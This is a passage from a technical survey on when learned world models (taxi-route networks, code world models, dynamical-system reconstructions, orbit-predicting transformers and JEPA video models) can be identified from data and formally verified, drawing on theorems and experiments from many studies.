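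The network failed mostly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the current intersection is weak, another can dominate, and the network then picks a turn that is legal at a different intersection. The correct pattern weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary data and 5.4% of the test routes, so even in this network many errors arose in states that were rare in the training data.

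When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs of routes that they inspected, the network's activity encoded the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test, so the test had partly measured something other than the map. A network's outputs therefore do not identify the mechanism that produced them, and an incoherent map drawn from its routes doesn't prove that its internal map is incoherent.

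This defence does not extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. In those, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, or 17% with noisy shortest paths. And even the good map is not yet a basis for a proof. At intersections not used to fit the readout, they could recover where a legal move leads in 89% of cases, so a verifier that extracted the map in this way would get about one street in nine wrong. (A transformer trained on planetary orbits, covered in the next section, raises similar questions for continuous motion.)

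### Programs that omit a rare rule

A code world model avoids some of these difficulties. A language model writes the rules of the environment as an ordinary program, and a planner uses the program to search for good actions. The program keeps track of the current state correctly, and people and verifiers can read it. But developers typically accept it once it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions, and as with the combination lock, that sample may miss rarely visited states where the program is wrong.

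*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates the problem of rarely visited states with a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. If a random game reveals a rule with probability r, then N independent random games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)^N, which is 36% for r = 0.0253 and N = 40.

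A program without the rule agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet the planner scored 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them. The missing rule affected less than 1% of positions, but those often decided the game. When language models wrote the programs from incomplete instructions, 9 of 20 passed the check, and for all 9 the sample happened to contain no game decided by the rule.

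A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), moves the problem to continuous motion. A cart can collect a small reward on its left or a large one on its right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. The wall is the omitted mode. The faulty program predicts that the cart will pass through it, but is exact everywhere else. The check compares the program with 40 random runs of 80 steps each.

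| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return when planning without the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

A planner with the correct model earned 17.77 by going left. The planner with the faulty program drove into the wall in every episode and stayed there, because the program predicted at each step that the large reward was within reach. Aguilar Martín defines the danger of the checking procedure as the expected loss from the programs it lets through. For a fixed faulty program, the danger is the loss from using it multiplied by (1 − r)^N. A second, independent sample of 40 runs lowers the chance of missing the wall at position 8 from 63% to 40%.

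The form of the model also affects how hard an error is to detect. Suppose two models' predictions can each change by at most L per unit change in the state or action. If the models differ by η at one point, they must differ by more than ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of it, so a random run can reveal the error by entering any part of that region. A program has no such limit, since a single missing "if" can completely change its predictions in an arbitrarily small region.

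Even when the sample included the rare event, more data did not always fix the program. In the chess-like game, the two GPT-5-series models tested did not learn the missing rule even from 54 real examples, although a sentence stating the rule was enough. With the cart and a similar pendulum, GPT-5-series models wrote the exact rule in 105 of the 111 cases where the sample contained the event. When the obstacle was a region in a plane, none of 156 attempts succeeded.

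Identifying that region also depends heavily on the assumed class of models. For a circular obstacle, Aguilar Martín calculated which circles were consistent with each sample. With the most varied data, every consistent circle was within 0.1 of the true centre and radius in 18 of 20 samples, compared with 6 of 20 for the basic data. But the smallest convex shape around the recorded points of entry was also consistent with all 20 samples, so the data determined the obstacle only for someone who already knew it was a circle.

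These results suggest checking the program where its planner will use it. In both studies, Aguilar Martín proved that the loss from a faulty model, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most the probability that the planner uses the model somewhere it is wrong. In a small game of hidden information from the earlier study, a faulty program passed a check against 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. But that planner already had the correct rules, so it was in effect Angluin's teacher.

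### Choosing which transitions to observe

Without a teacher, a learner can still choose informative experiments. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared passive and active data in a simulated software project. The project's state includes a backlog of work, a bug count and technical debt, meaning hasty work that causes trouble later. At certain steps, the bug count grows by the debt divided by a hidden number k, rounded down. With a debt of 4, the project gains no bugs whether k is 5 or 6. With a debt of 5, it gains one bug if k is 5 and none if k is 6. A learner therefore has to let debt build up to at least 5 before it can tell these two values of k apart.

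In an earlier test, Schwoebel and colleagues gave language models 1,000 random transitions and asked for a program. The best programs reproduced 43% of test transitions, compared with 100% when the model received the rules in words. A model with 30 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion, so they attributed the failures to the data. Both models are small by current standards, so this comparison alone cannot rule out a lack of ability.

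Their next experiment is better evidence because it involves no language model. They listed 108 candidate rules, with different values for k and for the effects of several actions, and eliminated each candidate as soon as it contradicted an observed transition. A passive learner watched random actions, while an active learner chose the action that best divided the remaining candidates and broke ties by releasing software, which builds up debt. Over five hidden rules, the active learner needed 11.2 transitions on average and the passive one 14.7. More importantly, the passive learner never identified two of the five rules within the allowed budget. Both had a large k, whose effect appears only at levels of debt that random actions rarely reach.

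The active learner succeeded because the list contained the true rule and some reachable transition always divided the candidates well. The clicking lock always has such a transition too, but the silent lock does not. Without a complete list, the learner faces Moore's problem again, since an unlisted rule could fit every observation.

Some behaviour never appears in passive data. *Checked Program Recovery from Execution Video* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs programs from recordings of their output. If an object moves only while somebody holds down a key, and nobody holds it during the recording, a program that does nothing fits the recording perfectly. The system therefore runs the original program, tries candidate keys, and accepts a reconstruction only if it matches both the passive recording and the one made while trying keys.

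Trying key sequences is harmless when the lock is a sandboxed program. But when the lock is on the radiation source, the only attempt that can distinguish the two automata also opens the door, so an engineer would have to remove the source before testing or read the code from the lock's circuits.

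## Dynamics seen in only part of their range: two resting states and planetary orbits

In a continuous system, unlike a combination lock, neighbouring states usually behave alike, so one might expect data from one region to determine what happens in the next. Whether they do depends on what the modeller assumes about the form of the dynamics. Take a state x that follows

dx/dt = x − x³

The system has resting states at −1, 0 and 1. It settles at 1 from any start above zero and at −1 from any start below zero. No trajectory crosses zero, so one that starts above zero never goes below it, however long the recording.

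A rival model that follows the same equation above zero and dx/dt = x below it fits the data perfectly. It is also twice continuously differentiable, because at zero both halves have a rate of 0, a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 0. From a start at −0.1, the true system settles at −1, but the rival passes −2 after three units of time, reaches about −15 after five and keeps falling without limit. A specification that x must never fall below −2 holds in the true system and fails in the rival.

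Requiring more smoothness doesn't help. Another rival adds 2x³·e^(−1/x²) to the true rule below zero and is identical to it above zero. All its derivatives match the true rule's at zero, because e^(−1/x²) vanishes faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. Under this rival too, every trajectory that starts below zero diverges.

### Extrapolating by an assumed form

Neither rival is analytic at zero. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic, and so are their sums and products. Two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree on the whole line. If the dynamics are analytic, exact data from positive starts therefore also determine the dynamics on the whole lower half. Less data is enough if we assume a particular formula. For example, a cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so exact rates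 at four different states determine it.

Real data are not exact. Suppose they confine the rate to within 0.01 of its true value for every x between 0 and 2, and the modeller assumes the rate is a polynomial of a given degree. The largest possible error outside that range then comes from the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, because no other polynomial of that degree that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval grows faster outside it.

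| Assumed degree | Largest error in the rate at x = −1 | Largest error at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 34 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 226,000 |

The true rate at x = −2 is +6, which pushes the state back up. If the modeller assumes a cubic, the rate there is at least 5 in every model consistent with the data, so a verifier can prove that x never falls below −2 if it starts above it. If the modeller assumes a polynomial of degree 5, the same data allow models in which x diverges.

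If the errors are random, more readings reduce them. At the usual 1/√N rate, the proof for degree 5 needs about 30 times as much data, and the proof for degree 10 needs more than a billion times as much. If the errors come from a badly calibrated sensor, more readings do not help. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) shows that once the samples are dense enough, adding more has no effect on the extrapolation error, which then depends on the samples' accuracy.

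Some assumptions extend the data without magnifying errors. If an engineer knows that the system is symmetric, so that the rate at −x is minus the rate at x, an error of 0.01 in the rate at x is also 0.01 at −x. But data from positive starting points cannot confirm the symmetry.

### Random inputs and analytic systems

Coin-toss inputs are enough to identify a controllable linear system. Musavi (2025), in *Learning in dynamical systems with guarantees*, a doctoral thesis, proved that random inputs are also enough for a large class of nonlinear systems of the form

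x(t+1) = Θ·φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

Here φ is a list of known functions, called features, and Θ is a matrix of unknown coefficients. A pendulum of unknown mass and length has this form, with the sine of its angle as one of the features. Earlier work found a system with piecewise-linear features that random inputs fail to identify. Musavi's result requires analytic features.

*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with random inputs, the least-squares error falls as 1/√T, where T is the length of the recording. Random inputs can leave the coefficients undetermined only if some weighted sum of the features is zero at every state and input that occurs. Because the features are analytic, a weighted sum that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set without volume, such as isolated points on a line or curves in a plane. The system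 cannot stay within such a set if the noise and inputs have at least partly continuous distributions, so each step has at least a fixed chance of providing information about any given weighted sum. The proof also assumes that the noise and inputs are bounded and that the system remains stable under them. The result still holds with a stabilising controller running if the controller's rule is analytic and the experimenter adds random inputs to its output.

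The theorem shows that the fixed chance is above zero but gives no general formula for its size, and in practice it can be tiny. Suppose the features are x, x² and x³, and weak noise keeps the state of the first example between 0.9 and 1.1. The sum x − 2x² + x³ equals x(1 − x)², which is at most 0.011 in this range. Adding it to x − x³ gives 2x − 2x², the standard equation for limited population growth. Both models rest at 1 and return to it at the same speed, so they are hard to tell apart from such a recording, but the second has no resting state below zero. A few recordings that start at 0.5, where the rates differ by 0.125, would distinguish the models much better than a long recording near 1.

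Musavi and colleagues also show why infinite differentiability is too weak an assumption. In their example,

x(t+1) = a·f(x(t) − 4) + b·u(t) + w(t)

where f(z) is e^(−1/z²) for positive z and zero otherwise. The true values of a and b are 1, inputs lie between −2 and 2, and noise lies between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3, so f is always zero and the data contain no information about a. Choosing the inputs more cleverly within the same limits would not help. For the same reason, a verifier can ignore a as long as those limits hold. If a later policy uses inputs of up to 4, the state can reach 5, and a begins to matter.

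### Systems with several attractors

An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories settle into, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a model trained on trajectories from some basins is accurate in the others.

Göring and colleagues measure errors in two ways. The statistical error compares how much time the model and the true system spend in each part of the state space, added up over all starting points. The topological error is the share of starting points from which the model ends in the wrong place or with the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. For starting points spread evenly between −2 and 2, the first rival in the example above has a topological error of one half. They proved that if a model misses an attractor, both errors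 are proportional to the volume of its basin. That volume is a poor measure of how much the miss matters for safety, because a small basin may contain the only dangerous outcome.

Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the assumed class that is perfect on the training basins is also perfect on the rest. This is identifiability applied to a system's long-run behaviour. One of their theorems covers methods such as SINDy, which represent the rate of change as a weighted sum of functions from a library. If the library contains the right functions, a single trajectory from one basin is enough, unless some weighted sum of the library functions is zero all along it. A trajectory around the circle x² + y² = 1 fails this condition, because a modeller can add any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the equations without changing the fit. Every trajectory of an undamped spring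 has this defect. They also give a test for it that uses only the data and the library.

Without a library, infinitely many continuously differentiable rules fit the training basins perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. Göring and colleagues construct such rules by choosing a patch in an unseen basin and smoothly blending in a new resting state there. The result holds for any training objective, because all these rules fit the data equally well.

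Their main experiment used the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction between two hollows:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

Three kinds of neural model, each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one hollow, all reproduced that hollow and failed on the other. More data from the first hollow made no difference, while data from both soon produced accurate models. SINDy found both hollows from data in one, but only when its library included the cubic term.

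Göring and colleagues then continued training 20 networks that already modelled both hollows correctly, using data from only one. The error in the other hollow rose about twentyfold, while the error in the first hardly changed. The networks could represent the true system, which fitted the data, but training still moved them away from it. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training error. Without data from the other hollow, many changes to the weights that spoil the model there leave the training error almost the same or slightly lower, so training drifts along them. Networks trained from scratch face another obstacle because the usual starting weights tend to give them a single attractor.

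*Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) tries to generalise to unseen regions with reservoir computers, networks in which training adjusts only the output layer. The theorem of Göring and colleagues implies that any such success must come from the network's built-in biases or from other assumptions, because infinitely many wrong models also fit the data. *Learning Beyond Experience* also notes that the boundaries between basins are often intertwined, so a small error at one step can move a trajectory into the wrong basin and change its entire future.

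### What chaos changes

Chaotic systems magnify small differences even within one basin. If differences grow 2.7-fold per unit of time, an error of one millionth in the starting state reaches 1 after about 14 units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 7 units. Since even a perfect model fails at long forecasts, Göring and colleagues reject the usual squared prediction error as a test of whether a model has captured such a system.

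However, the equations themselves may be recoverable, because every short stretch of data obeys them and a chaotic trajectory passes through many different states. Tran and Ward (2016), in *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, proved this for systems whose rates of change are polynomials. Their method recovers the equations exactly, even when outliers corrupt a large percentage of the measurements, if the data satisfy a strong form of the central limit theorem. This condition holds for the chaotic Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection.

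*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) shows that small one-step errors do not guarantee accurate long-run statistics, such as the share of time that a state spends above a threshold. Its theorem also requires the model to match the system's derivatives, meaning how the next state responds to a small change in the present one. The model's trajectory must also stay close to a true trajectory that is typical of the system.

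A simple rule shows why the trajectory has to be typical. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. From almost every starting number, the long-run average is 1/2. But if a computer rounds the starting number to 50 binary digits, each doubling removes one digit, and after 50 steps the number is 0 and stays there. The computed trajectory is exactly correct for the rounded number, which is within a quadrillionth of the intended one, but its long-run average is 0 instead of 1/2.

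When both conditions hold, a verifier may be able to estimate how often a chaotic system exceeds a limit without being able to predict when. But a recording of a chaotic system still stays within one basin. Göring and colleagues repeated their experiment on a system with two chaotic attractors, and the neural models again failed to recover the attractor they had not seen. SINDy, with a library of quadratic functions, recovered both.

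### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler described planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained these paths by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law. (Vafa also led the taxi experiment.)

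They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

Their inductive bias probe tests how a trained network generalises from a few examples of a new task. They created 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the true state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared its outputs on new orbits with those of an oracle, a simple model that was given the true state. A network that relied on the Newtonian state should give similar outputs for orbits with similar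 states. The network they tested often gave different outputs for such orbits, and it often gave similar outputs when the states were very different.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, on five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
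|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not depend on distance. The individual formulas probably mean little, since the search returns its best candidate even when the predictions follow no simple law. But the same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

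### The law and the learner's preference

In Newton's formula, the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the simulated orbits contain almost no information about that mass. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, and a planet's own mass has practically no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the dependence on distance to predict. The planets' positions do determine that dependence over the distances the planets cover, because each planet's acceleration can be calculated from them. A further version with two bodies of similar mass, in which both masses affect the motion, also failed, and the search returned m₁/e^r.

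The failure therefore comes mainly from the learner. Identifiability depends on the data and the assumed class of models, whereas the probe measures which function a particular learner chooses from the many that fit a few examples. A learner can miss a law that is identifiable. Conversely, a learner that favours cubic polynomials would extend x − x³ correctly below zero, even though the data also allow rules whose solutions diverge there. A verifier that relied on this success would be relying on the learner's preference for cubics.

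Training to predict the next step gives a network little reason to learn more of the state than that step requires. For example, Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but had the right set of legal next moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer's design explains the result with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors. With the best settings, the network predicted orbits more accurately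 with continuous coordinates than with bins.

Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, a linear formula could recover the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, which they attribute to its greater tolerance of noise.

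This shows that a designer can change which description a network learns without changing the law behind the data. It does not show that the Newtonian network would pass the original test, because Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network but did not test whether the network uses it on new tasks. Their data were also simpler, because the sun's pull is the same in every simulated system, so a planet's current position determines its acceleration. In the original data, the sun's mass varied tenfold. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network limited to two positions could not have worked out how strongly a given sun pulls.

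The two descriptions make different predictions once something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a spacecraft on a circular orbit fires its engine and speeds up by 42%, just enough to escape from the sun. A rule that continues the ellipse through the last hundred positions would at first predict that the spacecraft stays in orbit, while a rule that computes the force from its current position would predict that it escapes. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to do better in such unfamiliar situations, but did not test this. Both rules fit undisturbed orbits, but a few recorded engine burns could tell them apart.

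## A world model learned from video

A colour video frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, but a safety specification concerns quantities such as positions, speeds and distances. A model learned from video therefore has to infer a latent state, which nobody measures directly, while also learning how that state changes. In a linear system with hidden states, the data determine the state only up to a linear change of coordinates, but with images that change can also be nonlinear.

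### Encoder, predictor and collapse

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model of this kind, with 15 million parameters. An encoder network turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, its representation. A predictor network predicts the next representation from recent representations and actions. Training minimises the squared distance between this prediction and the encoder's output for the actual next frame. Yann LeCun proposed this design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. It doesn't predict pixels, so it can ignore details that don't help with prediction.

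The encoder can reduce this loss to its minimum by outputting the same list for every frame, which makes the predictor always right but the representations useless. Researchers call this collapse, and each method needs some constraint against it. LeWorldModel penalizes representations that, taken together, don't look like a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It checks this along 1,024 random directions.

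To plan, the program encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It then runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal's representation. After carrying out the first few actions, it encodes the new frame and replans. Neither training nor planning uses the true state, so whether the representation is related to that state is a separate question.

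### Still images are not enough

Suppose a film shows a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and normally distributed around the centre of the screen. We can describe each position by twisted coordinates, which we get by rotating the point around the centre by half a turn for every unit of distance from it. A ball half a unit to the right of the centre then gets the coordinates of a point half a unit above it, and a ball one unit to the right gets the coordinates of a point one unit to the left.

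The twist moves each point along a circle around the centre, and the density of the cloud is constant along each circle. The twisted coordinates are therefore also independent and normally distributed. A renderer that undoes the twist before drawing the ball produces identical images, so no number of still images can show which coordinates are real. In the twisted coordinates, the line in the limit "stay left of this line" becomes a spiral.

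Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this difficulty is general. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 for neural networks that learn from unlabelled data. Later work has found several assumptions that make recovery possible. The order of the frames helps because the true coordinates usually change more predictably than twisted ones. A recorded auxiliary variable, such as which of several machines a film shows, helps if it changes the distribution of the latent variables. Sparse mechanisms help because a mixture of variables tends to depend on more causes than a single variable.

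Interventions can also help. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved that a JEPA with d latent variables can recover each of them separately if at least 2d + 1 actions change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. The recovered variables may be in a different order and on stretched scales. In the Gaussian version of their model, the actions have to change how noisy each variable is, so a control that only shifts the average next state is not enough.

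### What passive video determines

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, turned the argument from time into a theorem about video without actions. They assume that the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians and that each follows

z(t+1) = ρ·z(t) + noise

with the same ρ between 0 and 1. Among all encoders whose output is Gaussian, the ones that change least from frame to frame are then exactly those that return the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

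The proof splits a representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one frame to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. For ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any bending of the coordinates, including the twist, therefore makes the representation less predictable. A rotation doesn't change the predictability, because every direction is equally predictable.

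Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent latent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only the Gaussian one guarantees linear recovery by this method. They concede that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables of a real scene are Gaussian. The learned representation cannot show this either, because training forces it to look Gaussian whether or not the true variables are.

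In simulations that met the assumptions, their method recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly (R² above 0.999). They then tested it on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian random process, R² reached 0.95. When a trained policy controlled the arm, R² never exceeded 0.5, although the arm and the camera were the same. The policy's data violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation mattered most. The result is still discouraging for a verifier, because most available video shows somebody or something pursuing a goal.

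### Adding actions

A theorem about passive video leaves open how the latent state responds to actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, settle this for systems of the form

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t) + noise

x(t) = g(z(t))

where z is the latent state, a the action and x the frame. The map g is unknown and may be highly nonlinear, but it must be invertible, so that each frame contains the whole state. States and actions in the log are jointly Gaussian, and the state again has variance 1 in every direction. Whether the log determines the model depends on two numbers.

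The first number, the representation margin, shows whether the theorem rules out an encoder that distorts the true variables nonlinearly. The previous state and action predict some share of the variance in each direction of the latent state. The margin is the smallest of these shares minus the square of the largest. If the shares are 60% and 50%, a nonlinear feature such as the square of the first variable can be at most 0.6² = 36% predictable. This is less than 50%, so the margin is 0.14, and the theorem excludes an encoder that replaces part of the second variable with a nonlinear function of the first. If the second share were 30%, the margin would be negative, and the theorem would no longer exclude that encoder.

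The other number measures excitation, which is the variance that remains in the action once the state is known, taken in the direction where it is smallest. It is zero for the chemical vessel under its original controller, and s² with a test signal of size s.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if both numbers are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss on unlimited data satisfy

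y = Q·z

F(y, a) = QAQᵀ·y + QB·a

where y is the representation, F is the predictor and Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The proof first notes that minimising the loss means making the representation as predictable as possible. With a positive representation margin, any nonlinear part lowers the predictability, so only a linear map remains, and the Gaussian constraint forces that map to be a rotation. Substituting it into the dynamics gives the predictor for all recorded combinations of state and action. Because the leftover variation in the actions is Gaussian, unlimited data eventually come arbitrarily close to every action, and the assumed continuity of F fills the gaps.

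An approximate version of the theorem bounds the squared error in the state by a constant times the excess training loss divided by the representation margin. A verifier cannot yet compute this bound because the theorem does not give the constant, and the excess loss is measured relative to a minimum that depends on the unknown system.

### A small error that grows a hundredfold

Suppose the log comes from a policy that takes a habitual action in each state and adds exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the rival model is correct except that it adds 0.5 times the departure from the habitual action to its prediction. Departures in the log are about 0.1, so the rival's predictions are off by about 0.05, and its mean squared error is 0.0025. If a new policy departs from the habitual action by about 1, the predictions are off by about 0.5 and the mean squared error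 is 0.25, a hundred times as large.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, for any excess error d on the recorded policy, some predictor in the class has exactly that error on the policy and an error of d/v on a wider spread of actions, where v is the smallest leftover variance in the actions. Exploration noise of 0.1 gives v = 0.01, which produces the factor of 100. With no exploration noise, v is zero and the log has the same closed-loop ambiguity as in the vessel example.

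The factor of 100 is attainable, and larger factors are possible. A departure of 1 is ten standard deviations of the exploration noise, so a log of any realistic length contains no such action. As with the driving logs, a verifier therefore needs an additional assumption about how the dynamics change with the action, for example that the effect is linear.

Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on systems with two latent variables and 100,000 transitions. They disguised the state with four invertible maps: a spiral, a parabolic shear, a sinusoidal shear and a composition of several waves. The "frames" were therefore pairs of numbers, not pictures. When the actions varied a lot, recovery improved for all four maps as the representation margin grew. Recovery changed smoothly where the margin passed through zero, so a positive margin is sufficient but apparently not necessary. Without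 exploration noise, the models predicted the effects of the recorded policy's actions accurately and those of other actions badly. More noise improved the predictions for other actions.

In the planning test, each model chose from the same 210 six-step action sequences to reach 180 goals, each of which could be reached exactly by at least one of the sequences. When the training data had little exploration noise, the models' predicted set of end points had the wrong shape, and the chosen sequences often ended far from the goal. With well-varied actions, the error almost disappeared. The distorted set of end points is more worrying for safety than the missed goals, because a verifier computes reachable sets from the same predictions.

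The theory covers only linear Gaussian dynamics, frames that show the full state, and a representation that is exactly Gaussian. It also identifies only the average next state, but a proof that bounds the probability of a rare accident also needs the distribution of the noise. Zhang and colleagues leave the finite-sample case to future work.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats finite samples for a variant of the JEPA loss. It bounds how much less likely a plan made in the representation is to reach the goal than the best plan. For plans of several steps, the paper assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The bound depends on the model's error for the action it predicts worst, so a low average error over the recorded actions doesn't guarantee a small bound.

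A developer could collect more data on the neglected actions, but has to know which ones to try. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's own estimates of its uncertainty are least reliable where it has seen little data. Their method takes plausible future states from ordinary video, infers which action would lead to each, and has the world model predict the result of that action. The robot then tries the action whose predicted result differs most from the intended state. On nine simulated tasks, this halved the data needed for a given accuracy. The robot still has to carry out those actions, even if they are dangerous.

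### Testing whether a model is faithful

These theorems describe ideal training on systems that meet their assumptions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined what three existing models had learned. They call a latent world model faithful if different states have different representations, and if encoding a state and then predicting the effect of an action gives the same result as carrying out the action and then encoding the new state.

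To test the first condition, they start the model from a recorded episode, give it the recorded actions and have it predict future representations without seeing more frames. They then compare these predictions with the encoder's output for the real frames. The score, called latent rollout consistency, is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. A collapsed model could also score well, so they separately train a small network to read positions and velocities from the representation.

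Two of the models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn from rewards and train a controller together with the world model. The third, LeWorldModel, learns without rewards. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and to reach a target with the two-jointed arm. None of the models was faithful when learned from camera images, and high rewards did not imply accurate predictions. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency was 30% after ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, but its controller still solves the task, perhaps because the networks that choose and evaluate actions compensate for the model's errors. A controller that gets a new observation after every action can work with a model that soon becomes inaccurate, but a verifier needs a model that stays accurate for longer because it computes a reachable set many steps ahead.

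Part of the trouble is that a single frame doesn't show velocity. The small decoding networks decoded positions with errors of 0–7% of a random baseline in most cases, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities with the images, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%. DreamerV3's fell from 64% to 38%, possibly because of how its architecture takes in the extra information.

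In a further experiment, the models received the complete state of CartPole, including velocities, instead of camera images. The state first passed through an invertible scrambling network. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one scrambling layers but failed with two or three. Its input still contained all the information about the state, but the model failed to extract it, much as the transformer trained on orbits failed to learn a law that its data determined. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since CartPole is neither linear nor Gaussian. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples and do not claim that all latent world models fail in this way.

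### Models that do better

In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, report much better predictions. They made two main changes. Their network predicts how fast the representation is changing instead of the next representation, and they train it on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one. To prevent collapse, they tried the Gaussian constraint and a contrastive one that pushes the representations of different moments apart. All the models in the table learned from camera images, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

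| Model | Parameters | Consistency after 1 second (average of three tasks) | Reward, pendulum | Reward, arm | Reward, CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 96% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 0.3 million | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

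LeWorldModel's rewards understate how well it does the task its developers designed it for. In their own test with the arm, it reached 82% of goals that were 25 steps away and 53% of those 200 steps away. The contrastive version of world2vec reached 86% and 80%.

CartPole from images remains unsolved for models that learn without rewards. The Gaussian version predicted its own representation with a consistency of 89%, and separately trained copies agreed with one another at 97%, but a decoder could recover only 39% of the variation in the true state from that representation. These results suggest that consistency alone is weak evidence that a model has captured the true state.

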